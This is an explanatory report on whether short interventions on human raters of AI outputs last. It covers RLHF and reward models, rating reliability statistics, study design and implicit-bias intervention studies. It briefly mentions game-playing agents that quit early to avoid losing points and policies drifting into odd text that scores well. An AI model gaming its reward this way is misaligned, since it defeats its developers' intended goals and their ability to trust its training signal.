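# Whether short interventions on human raters of AI have lasting effects

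## How people's ratings shape AI systems

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called raters or annotators, to judge the systems' outputs. They use these judgments to train new models and to test finished ones. A rater may compare two answers to the same question, score an answer for harmfulness, or mark invented facts in a summary. These judgments can shift with the rater's mood or tiredness and with the wording of the task, so developers might hope to improve them with a short intervention just before raters start work. Whether any improvement lasts beyond that session matters because of how ratings are used to train models.

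People's ratings shape AI systems mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that its designer's formula computes from its performance. For many tasks nobody knows how to write the formula, and programs can exploit flaws in a bad one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions game-playing agents that quit early to avoid losing points. RLHF replaces the formula with human judgments. The modern version goes back to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed inferring a program's goal from comparisons between behaviors.

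### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard method for training language models with human feedback comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built by retraining its earlier model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors who did well on a screening test for spotting harmful outputs and for sensitivity to what different groups prefer. The work then had three steps.

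1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons: a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for answers that raters would tend to prefer.
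3. The language model, which at this stage goes by the name of policy, answered some 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the policy so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

The second step needs a rule for turning choices into scores, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, illustrates the raw material with two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering; the other is vague about light and the atmosphere, and the rater picks the first. If the reward model gives the first answer a score of a and the second a score of b, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a rater prefers the first at

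P(first over second) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

If the first answer has a score of a = 2 and the second has a score of b = 1, the predicted share of raters who choose the first is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. The predicted share is 50 percent when the scores are equal and about 95 percent when the first answer's score is higher by 3.

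Fitting uses the formula in reverse, searching for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the first answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the second, so surprising choices change the scores more. Lambert notes that the Bradley-Terry form is a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and stayed in use. It has no term for the circumstances in which the rater chose.

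The third step trains the policy to maximize the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL(policy ‖ reference). The KL term measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the reference, the model it started as, and β sets how much weight this term gets. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, but it does not correct a reward model that has learned the wrong preference.

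This procedure has large effects. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Two training contractors shown the same pair of outputs made the same choice 72.6 percent of the time. To check whether the reward model could predict the choices of people whose ratings it had not been trained on, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4 percent for contractors in the training groups and only slightly lower, 69.6 percent, for those in the fifth. The test did not measure whether the same people would make the same choices a month later.

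Companies now buy such comparisons in bulk. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's course textbook, describes a typical smaller contract, worth around half a million dollars, in which a vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches while they and the vendor calibrate. Raters often use a graded scale to show how much better one response is than the other, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before they train the reward model. Choices that raters found nearly impossible then count as much as obvious ones, and these are presumably the choices that a passing mood or a recent reminder can change.

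### Where human ratings remain in use

AI systems now do much of the rating, partly because they are cheaper. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that one preference judgment costs between $1 and $10 or more from a human, and less than a cent from an AI model. Text from strong models has also largely replaced human writing in the example answers used for the first step of the recipe. In mathematics, and for instructions that software can check, such as "begin every sentence with the letter g", a program can determine which answer is right, so no rater has to give a preference.

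Preference data come from both people and AI models. Academic studies find that AI judgments perform about as well as human ones on many chat tasks, and later studies support sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model. The leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public, and Lambert reports that as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

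Human feedback also still matters in safety training, although developers began using AI feedback there early. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 for its Claude models, a model judges answers against written principles. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF may not capture genuine preferences, but still lists safety training, personalization and evaluation among the areas where preference-based supervision remains central. In evaluation, AI judges do most of the rating, but developers need human labels to know whether a benchmark or a judge can be trusted. Studies that Lambert cites found that AI judges are inconsistent and favor text they wrote themselves.

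Fewer human ratings go into a model than in 2022, but some of those that remain carry more weight. When developers use a human label to check an AI judge, that label affects every verdict they then accept from the judge. A rule of thumb from the early debates holds that human data are noisy but unbiased on the whole, while AI data are less noisy but biased. The claim about human data assumes that raters' errors point in different directions, which is less safe when every rater has just had the same preparation.

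### Interventions in a single session

A session-level intervention is something done to raters just before or during one rating session to change how they judge.

The first is a bias warning, shown on a screen before the first comparison. Raters read that people tend to reward longer answers, and are asked not to count length in an answer's favor. Lambert lists wordiness among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models.

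Another short intervention is a mood induction. Raters watch a five-minute film clip chosen to make them cheerful or sad, then score replies to people who describe a personal crisis. Because the clip contains no information about the task, any change in their scores comes from a transient state, a passing condition that affects a rater's judgments while it lasts.

The last is a short training module, with ten minutes of worked examples on a topic such as the difference between discussing a crime and helping with one. Raters get a correction after each mistake. The module is meant to teach them something they can use again. The onboarding of the InstructGPT contractors was similar, but bigger and longer. OpenAI trained them at the start, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room throughout the project.

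That project also shows how much labels depend on what raters are told beforehand. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user while collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. When a user requests something dangerous, those instructions can lead a rater to rank the same two answers in opposite orders, even if the rater's beliefs haven't changed. Instructions can be repeated at every session, but the effect of a mood or a newly learned caution has to last without repetition, and how well it lasts depends on what the mood or caution acted on.

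### What a rating expresses

A rater who picks one of two answers may be reporting a view they already held. That view should stay the same a month later and under different wording, and it should fit with the rater's other opinions and behavior. But the rater may instead have formed a preference on the spot, or had no preference and clicked because the task required it. The interface records the same click in all three cases. Political scientists and psychologists studied the last two cases long before people began rating chatbots.

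A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. The classic evidence comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, whose *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used a panel of American adults who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when coin-flipping would have produced 10. Their 1956 answers also predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better.

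Converse proposed that on any such issue, some people had perfectly stable opinions and the rest answered at random. If so, anyone who switched sides between the first and second interviews must have answered at random, and their second and third answers should be uncorrelated. Those who did not switch would include both people with stable opinions and people who happened to give the same random answer twice. On whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, the model predicted a correlation of 0 for those who switched and 0.47 for those who did not, and the observed correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

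The fit was poorer on the other issues, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds. A rival explanation is that most people do have a position, but vague questions measure it badly. Converse replied that people who had independently shown concern about an issue gave much steadier answers to the same questions, so the wording alone could not explain the instability. The dispute bears directly on rating work, because a better question or more answers will recover real opinions from the noise a bad question adds, but if raters have no opinion, more answers only give a more precise average that doesn't reflect one.

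Constructed preferences are different because the person does weigh something. They form the preference when asked, from whatever considerations are salient at that moment. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thought the research on preferences favored the third umpire's view.

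His best-known evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers split about evenly when they chose between the two. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87 percent of those who had chosen the safer bet put the higher price on the riskier one. People seem to focus on the sums of money when they set a price and on the odds when they choose. Economists tried to eliminate the effect with higher stakes and clearer instructions, but succeeded only in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

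These reversals are not random, and some gamblers persisted in them. A constructed preference can therefore look perfectly reliable while the question and its setting stay the same, but it shifts when they change, and sometimes just with time. Simon (2008) found that shifts in preference had returned to baseline after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another, and suggested that people construct preferences to make the decision at hand and are not bound by them later.

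All of this evidence comes from voters, gamblers and laboratory volunteers. Ghafouri and colleagues made the most direct attempt to apply it to AI rating. They searched PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, and found 44 cases where one person had scored an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The team classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, and most of the rest as mistakes in doing the task.

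Those proportions don't show what share of all ratings is unstable, because the 44 cases were selected for inconsistency. The sorting also relied on content. A wild score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude because a greeting offers little to have a preference about, but a careless rater could give much the same score. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings probably reflect stable preferences in the many comparisons where one answer is clearly better. They expect problems mainly with value-laden questions, such as those about harm, political neutrality and emotional support.

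Developers would also most want to warn or train raters on those questions. The distinction suggests that a brief intervention will meet some resistance where raters already hold a settled judgment. Where they construct a preference while rating, the intervention can change which considerations come to mind, and the label may change back once the reminder fades. With a non-attitude, a cue could turn a random answer into a consistent one that still represents nobody's view. In all three cases, the ratings from that session might look better by the developer's own standard.

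The reward model learns only from the ratings people give during the session, then scores answers to prompts that no rater has seen. The AI system trained on those scores may serve the public for months, on tasks unlike any the raters saw. An intervention that improves people's judgment for an hour could therefore shape a system long after they have gone back to judging as they did before. It is unclear whether they would still give the same ratings by then, or would want those ratings applied to everything else the system does.

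## What it means for an effect on raters to last

A developer who reports that a warning about length bias had a lasting effect could mean that the raters still judge differently a month later, that a second round of rating would produce the same labels, or that the raters now discount length in kinds of text the warning never covered. Any one of these claims can be true when the others are false, so each needs its own name and test.

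### Persistence, reproducibility and transfer

Persistence is how long an intervention's effect on raters lasts, measured against a control group that did not receive it. If a warning about answer length makes raters score long answers ten points lower on average, and a month later they still score them ten points below the control group, the effect has persisted for that month. The labels may still not be repeatable, because a rater whose scores vary by 20 points from day to day will often put the same two answers in a different order. The effect may also be limited to chatbot answers, with the warned raters scoring long summaries the same way the control group does.

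Reproducibility concerns whether the labels would come out the same if someone collected them again. In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) distinguish it from the reliability of a single collection, which they judge mainly by how well the raters agree with one another. Measuring reproducibility requires repeating the collection, under the same conditions or deliberately different ones. Inel and colleagues write that data for AI is typically collected only once, and they knew of only a few experiments that had looked at repeatability.

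Labels can be reproducible even if the raters have not changed permanently. If a vendor shows the same cheerful film clip before every session, the raters may give the same generous scores to replies about personal crises each time, even if the mood fades by evening and never affects their other work. Without the clip, the scores would fall. Anyone who claims that labels are reproducible therefore has to say which conditions the second collection repeats.

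Transfer means that the effect appears with new items, tasks or settings. A bad mood can transfer widely for an hour, leading the rater to mark down poems, legal advice and computer code alike. By the next morning the mood has lifted, and the rater would label all of them differently if they repeated the session.

How a developer collects data determines which claim matters. If it trains its raters once, at the start of a six-week contract, the effect needs to persist. Persistence isn't necessary if the developer repeats a reminder at every session, but it still needs to know whether another batch of labels collected the same way would teach a model the same preference. If the raters practiced on chatbot answers and will spend the contract on medical summaries, the effect must also transfer to the new task.

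### Why one long session is not enough

To see what a second session adds, it helps to treat each score as a sum:

score = stable judgment + session state + momentary error.

A rater's stable judgment is the average score they would give over many sessions. The session state is whatever pushes their scores in the same direction throughout one session, such as tiredness, mood or a warning they have just read. Momentary error affects a single answer, as when the rater misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button.

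Psychologists formalize this in latent state-trait theory. As Nacke and Mayer (2025) explain in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, the variances of the three parts add up to the variance of the observed scores. The stable part's share of the total is the measure's consistency, the session part's share is its occasion-specificity, and the sum of the two shares is its reliability. A questionnaire about how anxious people feel right now should have high occasion-specificity, and one about how anxious they generally are should have high consistency. Under this definition of reliability, a score that precisely records a rater's passing mood counts as reliable.

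Suppose that many raters score answers for harmfulness, and that the variance of a single score is 100. Stable differences between raters contribute 50, session states 20 and momentary error 30. Now average each rater's scores over ten items in one session. The ten momentary errors are independent and partly cancel, so their variance falls to a tenth. The session state does not cancel, because the same state is present in all ten scores. The variance of the average is

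50 + 20 + 30/10 = 73,

and the stable share is 50/73, or about 0.68. This is also the correlation to expect between the averages from two such sessions. If the raters instead judge one item in each of ten sessions, every score comes with a fresh session state, and both kinds of disturbance shrink:

50 + 20/10 + 30/10 = 55.

The stable share rises to 50/55, or about 0.91, for the same amount of rating. Adding items to the single session, even thousands, could not raise the share above 50/70, or about 0.71.

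The general formula, which Vispoel, Lee and Chen (2026), in *Quantifying Effects of Item Wording and Multiple Sources of Measurement Error*, apply to questionnaires, is

stable share = S / (S + I/n + T/m + E/(n × m)),

where S is the stable variance, T the session variance, E the momentary error, n the number of items and m the number of sessions. I is the variance from people's particular reactions to particular items, which the example sets to zero. Only m, the number of sessions, reduces T.

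Data from a single session can't reveal the problem, because a session state makes a rater's scores within that session resemble each other just as a stable judgment would. Cronbach's alpha, the usual single-session coefficient, counts both as reliable, and in the example it would be 70/73, or 0.96. Schmidt, Le and Ilies (2003) found session effects in all three of the trait domains they examined, with the largest in emotional traits, and concluded that the nearly universal use of alpha leads researchers to overestimate reliability. Most rating projects sample only one session, so they can't estimate how much scores vary between sessions. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on physiological measurement, calls a source of variation that can't be estimated for this reason a hidden facet.

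In the worked example, the session accounts for 20/73 of the variance, or 27 percent, which is high by the standards of ordinary psychological tests. Vispoel and colleagues gave 1,796 students a ten-item questionnaire about their physical appearance twice, a week apart, and attributed 4.4 percent of the variance in total scores to the session, compared with 7.4 percent for a well-known self-esteem scale. Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, had 255 students repeat 24 tests of memory, attention and reasoning after two weeks, and found that very little of the variance came from the session. The session could matter more for raters of AI, because a preference between two chatbot replies formed on the spot has less to keep it steady than a person's existing self-image or reasoning ability.

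Studies of AI rating rarely have the data to distinguish a rater's temporary state from a stable tendency. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyzed ratings that three annotators gave to emojis chosen by language models. Differences between annotators accounted for 29.1 percent of the random variation, annotators' particular reactions to particular items for 22.9 percent, and residual noise for 32.6 percent. The analysis has no term for the rating session, so an annotator who was in a bad mood would look the same as one who is always strict. On a comparable scale, the choice of language model, which the benchmark is meant to measure, explained 0.7 percent of the total. Removing one annotator lifted Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first, and removing another dropped it to last. With so few annotators, a temporary change in how one of them rates could plausibly reorder the results.

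Adding raters can help at least as much as adding sessions. In *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, each of 299 students in a clinical setting was scored by three different raters, on two occasions each. Differences between raters accounted for 59 percent of the variance and differences between occasions for 18 percent, so extra raters made the average score far more reliable than extra occasions did. Raters' moods on a given day are mostly unrelated, so they cancel across a large group, much as momentary errors cancel across items. Averaging does not remove the effect of a warning that all the raters received.

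### Measuring agreement between two sessions

Test-retest reliability is how closely scores from one occasion match the same people's scores on a later one. *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* (Qin, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) quotes the US Food and Drug Administration's definition, which adds the condition that no change is expected in the thing being measured between the two occasions. An intervention is meant to cause such a change, so if raters took a training module between the two sessions, a poor match may mean that the training worked.

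The simplest coefficient is the test-retest correlation, usually Pearson's r, which divides the covariance of the first and second scores by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 whenever the second scores rise in a straight line with the first. Suppose three raters give average scores of 40, 60 and 80 just after reading something that makes them lenient, and 30, 50 and 70 a month later. The correlation is 1, although every rater's average has dropped by ten points. Because the correlation stays the same when an effect wears off equally in everyone, it is a poor way to test whether the effect lasts.

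The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can reflect such a drop. It is the variance of interest divided by the total variance, and its versions differ in what they count as error. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain that the consistency version ignores a shift shared by everyone, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error. For the three raters, the variance between people is 400, the ten-point shift adds 50, and there is no other error, so the consistency ICC is 400/400, or 1, and the agreement ICC is 400/450, or 0.89. Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing both because a gap between them shows a systematic change. Qin and colleagues prefer the agreement version for retests because people whose condition is stable should get the same score twice, not just keep their rank.

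An ICC also depends on how much the raters differ from one another. If they are very similar, the variance between them is small and the ICC is lower, even if each rater is just as consistent. This could easily happen with contractors whom a developer has screened for similar judgments. People often treat values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good, but these cutoffs mean little across different groups of raters.

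For labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", the standard coefficient is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives it as

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe),

where Po is the observed share of matching labels and Pe the share that chance alone would produce. Suppose a rater labels the same 100 answers in January and in March, calls half of them harmful each time, and gives 90 the same label. Chance would produce 50 matches, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.80. Now suppose the rater calls only ten answers harmful each time and again gives 90 the same label. Two labels of "harmless" will now match by luck 81 percent of the time and two labels of "harmful" 1 percent of the time. Pe is 0.82 and kappa only 0.44. Statisticians call this combination of high observed agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. It is awkward for safety work,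 where harmful answers may be rare, and a reader needs both the raw agreement and kappa to judge such a result.

Two studies from late 2026 measured how consistently people judge AI outputs when retested. In one, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal details. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. Agreement was 74 percent when they had first called one answer "much" better and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly" better. The team then kept only the strong preferences for its reward model. With two equally popular options, 68 percent agreement would give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.36. Chance agreement was probably a little lower in this study,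 because participants could also answer "about the same".

In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored a set of images again after six months. Agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.54 on a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Several scores fell because the rater noticed flaws the second time, such as an implausible guide dog or a cane used incorrectly. The second batch was also smaller, so the rater may have paid more attention to each image. The later scores may therefore have been better, and the mismatch is weak evidence about whether the rater's standards had changed.

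Nobody in either study received an intervention between the sessions. If a third of choices can reverse within three days without one, a researcher who warns raters and then finds that a third of their choices have reversed can't tell whether the warning had any effect. Both samples are tiny, but they show why studies of interventions need a control group.

### Steady answers that are wrong

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes a common usage in which agreement with another rater is called reliability and agreement with a gold standard is called validity. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, just as a kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too high is consistent but wrong. Most preference questions have no gold standard, so it is tempting to accept reliability in place of validity.

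In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each applies their own reading at every session. Both would score well on a retest, but neither may be measuring what the developer intended. Consistency checks cannot detect this error, so finding it requires interviews with raters or statistical comparisons of how different groups respond to the same items. Better-studied fields have the same problem. Robison and colleagues recount how psychologists replaced unreliable tests of attention control with more reliable ones, but still disagree about whether those tests measure anything beyond processing speed.

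An intervention can make ratings more repeatable without making them more accurate. For example, a warning about length bias might leave raters with a simple rule, such as choosing the shorter answer whenever in doubt. Because the rule is easy to remember and apply, the ratings would become more repeatable and the effect might well last for months, but a model trained on those ratings would learn to leave out information.

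Selecting raters for consistency can also change the results. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently raters scored similar prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The link between consistency and higher ratings may partly result from how consistency is measured, since someone who gives every prompt the maximum score counts as perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

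Another difficulty is that a group average can stay the same while individual raters change. Suppose 60 of 100 raters call an answer harmful in January. By March, 15 of them have switched to harmless and 15 others have switched to harmful. The total is still 60, so a developer who asks all 100 and compares totals will not notice that 30 raters changed their labels. If the developer instead asks three raters per item and takes the majority, the result will be "harmful" about 65 percent of the time, and two separate panels of three will disagree on 46 percent of such items.

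Conversely, a measure can show a dependable effect on a group while giving undependable scores for individuals. Rocha and colleagues call this the reliability paradox. Laboratory tasks became popular because nearly everyone responds to them in the same way, which produces a solid average effect but leaves few differences between people for a retest to reproduce. Low retest correlations are a common complaint about the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task used to infer associations from response speed. Such a measure can still show whether a warning affected a group of raters, but not which of them it affected.

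### A study that would test all three claims

The decomposition and the coefficients together determine most of the design. If the intervention is the warning about length, researchers could randomly assign raters to three groups. One group reads the warning, a control group reads a neutral page of the same length, and the third gets a sham intervention, which can change the measure without changing the attitude it is meant to measure. The sham could be a bare instruction to take ten points off any long answer. Researchers on implicit bias have taught people to fake the timed test for the same purpose. If the sham lowers the scores as much as the warning does, lower scores alone are not evidence that raters have changed their minds about length.

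Random assignment also deals with an ambiguity in the session state. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* points out that when researchers neither know nor control the situation, the state term mixes the situation's effect on everyone with each person's reaction to it. When raters are randomly assigned to read the warning or not, the difference between the group averages isolates the warning's average effect.

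All three groups then immediately rate the same answers, some of which appear twice in the session. A month later they rate again, without any warning or instruction. This second session consists of answers they have already rated, new answers of the same type, and long texts of a different type, such as summaries.

Persistence is the gap between the warned group and the control group at the second session. If the warning lowered scores for long answers by eight points at first and by two points after a month, a quarter of the effect has lasted. Comparing the warned raters with their own earlier scores would not isolate the warning's effect, because people change with practice alone. Robison and colleagues make the same point about programs meant to improve cognition, whose benefits researchers must compare with the gains from repetition alone. The second session also needs new answers, since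 raters who remember their old scores may just repeat them.

The gap on the summaries measures transfer. To measure reproducibility, the researchers check how often each rater gives an old answer the same label in both sessions, and compare this with the answers that appeared twice in one sitting. If raters repeat their label 90 percent of the time within a session and 75 percent between sessions, momentary error explains the first 10 points of disagreement, and the other 15 come from something that changed during the month. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

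The number of raters depends on the effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of scores within a group. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

raters. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent. An effect of d = 0.3 requires about 175 raters per group, and an effect of d = 0.1 about 1,570. An effect that fades to a third of its original size therefore takes nine times as many people to detect. If researchers plan for the immediate effect and recruit 175 per group, they will detect a surviving effect of 0.1 only about 15 percent of the time. Their report that the effect was "no longer significant" would be the likely outcome whether the warning had worn off completely or only mostly.

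To show that an effect has faded, researchers have to compare the immediate gap directly with the delayed one. In the worked example, where scores from two ten-item sessions correlate at 0.68, detecting a fall from d = 0.3 to d = 0.1 would take about 250 raters per group.

Better measurement reduces the sample sizes needed, because noise inflates the standard deviation and makes d smaller. With the variances used earlier, detecting the effect of a warning that lowers scores by three points would require the following sample sizes.

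| What each rater does | Variance of the rater's average | d | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 100 | 0.30 | 175 |
| Ten items in one session | 73 | 0.35 | 128 |
| One item in each of ten sessions | 55 | 0.40 | 96 |

The last row suits a lasting effect better than a fading one because it averages over the period in which the effect may disappear. The sample size in every row is the number of raters, not ratings. If thirty people each score a thousand answers, the sample size for measuring how a warning affects people is still thirty.

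Some raters will also fail to come back. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) repeated kidney-allocation scenarios over ten sessions, and only 29 of the 82 recruits in its second study gave every response. At that rate, a study would have to recruit nearly 500 raters per group to end with 175. Robison and colleagues, who offered a $40 bonus for finishing, kept 249 of the 272 students who began their four sessions. Paying raters to stay also guards against bias in the comparison. If the raters who found the warning irritating are the ones who leave, those who return a month later will make the warned group look more persuaded than it was.

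## How quickly implicit-bias interventions fade

Some of the most careful tests of whether short interventions last come from research on racial bias. In two studies, psychologists gave more than 6,000 students one of nine brief interventions or none, tested them immediately, and tested most of them again hours or days later. The students did a timed task sorting faces and words rather than judging AI outputs, so the results apply to AI rating only by analogy. But the studies had a control group, a sham intervention and a delayed test, and most experiments on short interventions lack even the delayed test.

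### How the Implicit Association Test works

In the race version of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), faces and words appear one at a time, and the participant sorts them with two keys as quickly as possible. In one block, Black faces and bad words share a key, and White faces and good words share the other. In another block, the pairings are reversed. Most people who take the test in the United States are faster when Black faces share a key with bad words, and psychologists interpret the difference in speed as an implicit preference for White people.

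The standard score is

D = (mean time with Black and good on one key − mean time with Black and bad on one key) / standard deviation of the person's times across both blocks.

A student who averages 820 milliseconds in the first pairing and 675 in the second, with a standard deviation of 250, has a D of 145/250, or 0.58. Dividing by the person's own standard deviation keeps people from getting high scores merely because they respond slowly or erratically. D is a score for one person and differs from the effect size d, which compares groups.

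FitzGerald, Martin and colleagues (2019) note in *Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes* that one of the test's creators warned against using it to predict an individual's behavior. The intervention studies instead use it to compare groups.

### The contest of 2014

By the early 2010s psychologists had published many ways to lower IAT scores but had seldom compared them, so Lai, Marini and colleagues held a contest, reported in *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (2014). Research teams submitted 17 interventions, and the organizers tested each one an average of 3.7 times in four studies with 17,021 participants. Teams could revise their entries between studies. One team's story about surviving a disaster among helpful Black characters failed at first but succeeded after the team added White villains.

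Eight of the 17 interventions lowered scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). The successful ones mostly showed people examples of admirable Black people and hateful White people, paired Black faces with positive words, or gave people a strategy for overriding bias. Asking participants to take another person's perspective, think about equality or feel a positive emotion did not lower scores. The effects transferred poorly even within one sitting. No intervention consistently changed the racial preferences people reported when asked directly, and the reductions in implicit bias extended only weakly to implicit preferences about Asian and Hispanic people.

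Participants took the IAT straight after the intervention, so the contest selected for immediate change.

### Nine interventions and a second test

In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) tested the eight successful entries, and a sham that had also lowered scores, with a second session added. The most effective real intervention in the contest had been a vivid second-person story. A White man attacks the reader, who is walking at night, and throws them into the trunk of his car, and a young Black man rescues them. Another was a simulated dodgeball game with loyal Black teammates and cheating White opponents. In the if-then plan, participants resolved to think "good" whenever they saw a Black face. The sham taught participants to fake the test by slowing down when "Black" shared a key with "bad" and speeding up when "White" did.

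Study 1 had 1,021 non-Black undergraduates from one Canadian and one American university, and 872 of them returned after an average of 3.3 days. Study 2 had 5,295 from 17 American universities, and 4,888 of them returned after an average of 1.9 days. The effects below are given as d relative to the control group, so a positive number means less preference for White people than in that group.

| Intervention | Study 1, immediate | Study 1, delayed | Study 2, immediate | Study 2, delayed |
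|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid story | 0.67 | −0.24 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Practice IAT with admired Black and hated White people | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Dodgeball game | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Disaster story with Black friends and White enemies | 0.35 | −0.34 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Reading in favor of multiculturalism | 0.24 | −0.32 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Pairing faces with words | 0.11 | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
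| Pairing faces with words, key-press version | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| If-then plan | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Faking the test (sham) | 0.90 | −0.16 | 1.06 | 0.06 |

Study 1 alone provides limited evidence. Lai and colleagues required significance at the 1 percent level because they were running many tests. At that level, the study had only a 38 percent chance of detecting a typical effect from the contest immediately, and 31 percent after the delay. Five of the nine interventions had a significant immediate effect. The negative delayed effects are weak evidence that the interventions backfired, because with 70 to 100 people in each group, an estimate of −0.24 could easily be off by 0.3 in either direction. The control group's average also fell between the two sessions, from 0.54 to 0.44, probably because people's scores drop as they get used to the test.

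Study 2 had a 99 percent chance of detecting the same typical effect at either session. In the immediate test, eight interventions significantly lowered scores and the ninth narrowly missed significance. With both studies pooled, all nine lowered scores. After the delay, none met the threshold for significance. The if-then plan came closest, with a p-value of 0.026, which Lai and colleagues treated as a likely false positive because they had made so many comparisons. Dropout does not explain the result, since people were about equally likely to return whichever intervention they had received.

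A small part of the effects may have lasted. All nine delayed effects in Study 2 are positive, averaging 0.08, but they share one control group, so a slightly high score in that group by chance would raise all nine. In the pooled data, the vivid story's effect fell from 0.52 to 0.07, with a 95 percent interval reaching 0.18, so probably no more than about a third of it lasted. The if-then plan's effect fell from 0.44 to 0.12, with an interval reaching 0.24, so as much as half of it may have lasted.

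It is harder to say how fast the effects disappeared. People who came back sooner showed no more of an effect than people who came back later, so Lai and colleagues concluded that the effects faded within a day or so. Because of an emailing mistake in Study 1, 91 people took the second session less than an hour after the first, but that is only about nine per group, far too few to trace a decline. It remains unknown whether an effect that begins at nine in the morning lasts until four in the afternoon, which matters to anyone planning a rating shift.

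### What the sham shows about the other eight

Learning to fake the test had the largest immediate effect in both studies, about twice that of the vivid story in Study 2. Learning which key to press slowly presumably didn't change students' feelings about race, so choosing the intervention with the largest immediate effect would have meant choosing one unrelated to attitudes. Scores in the faking group were nearly twice as spread out as in the control group, which fits some students following the instruction and others ignoring it.

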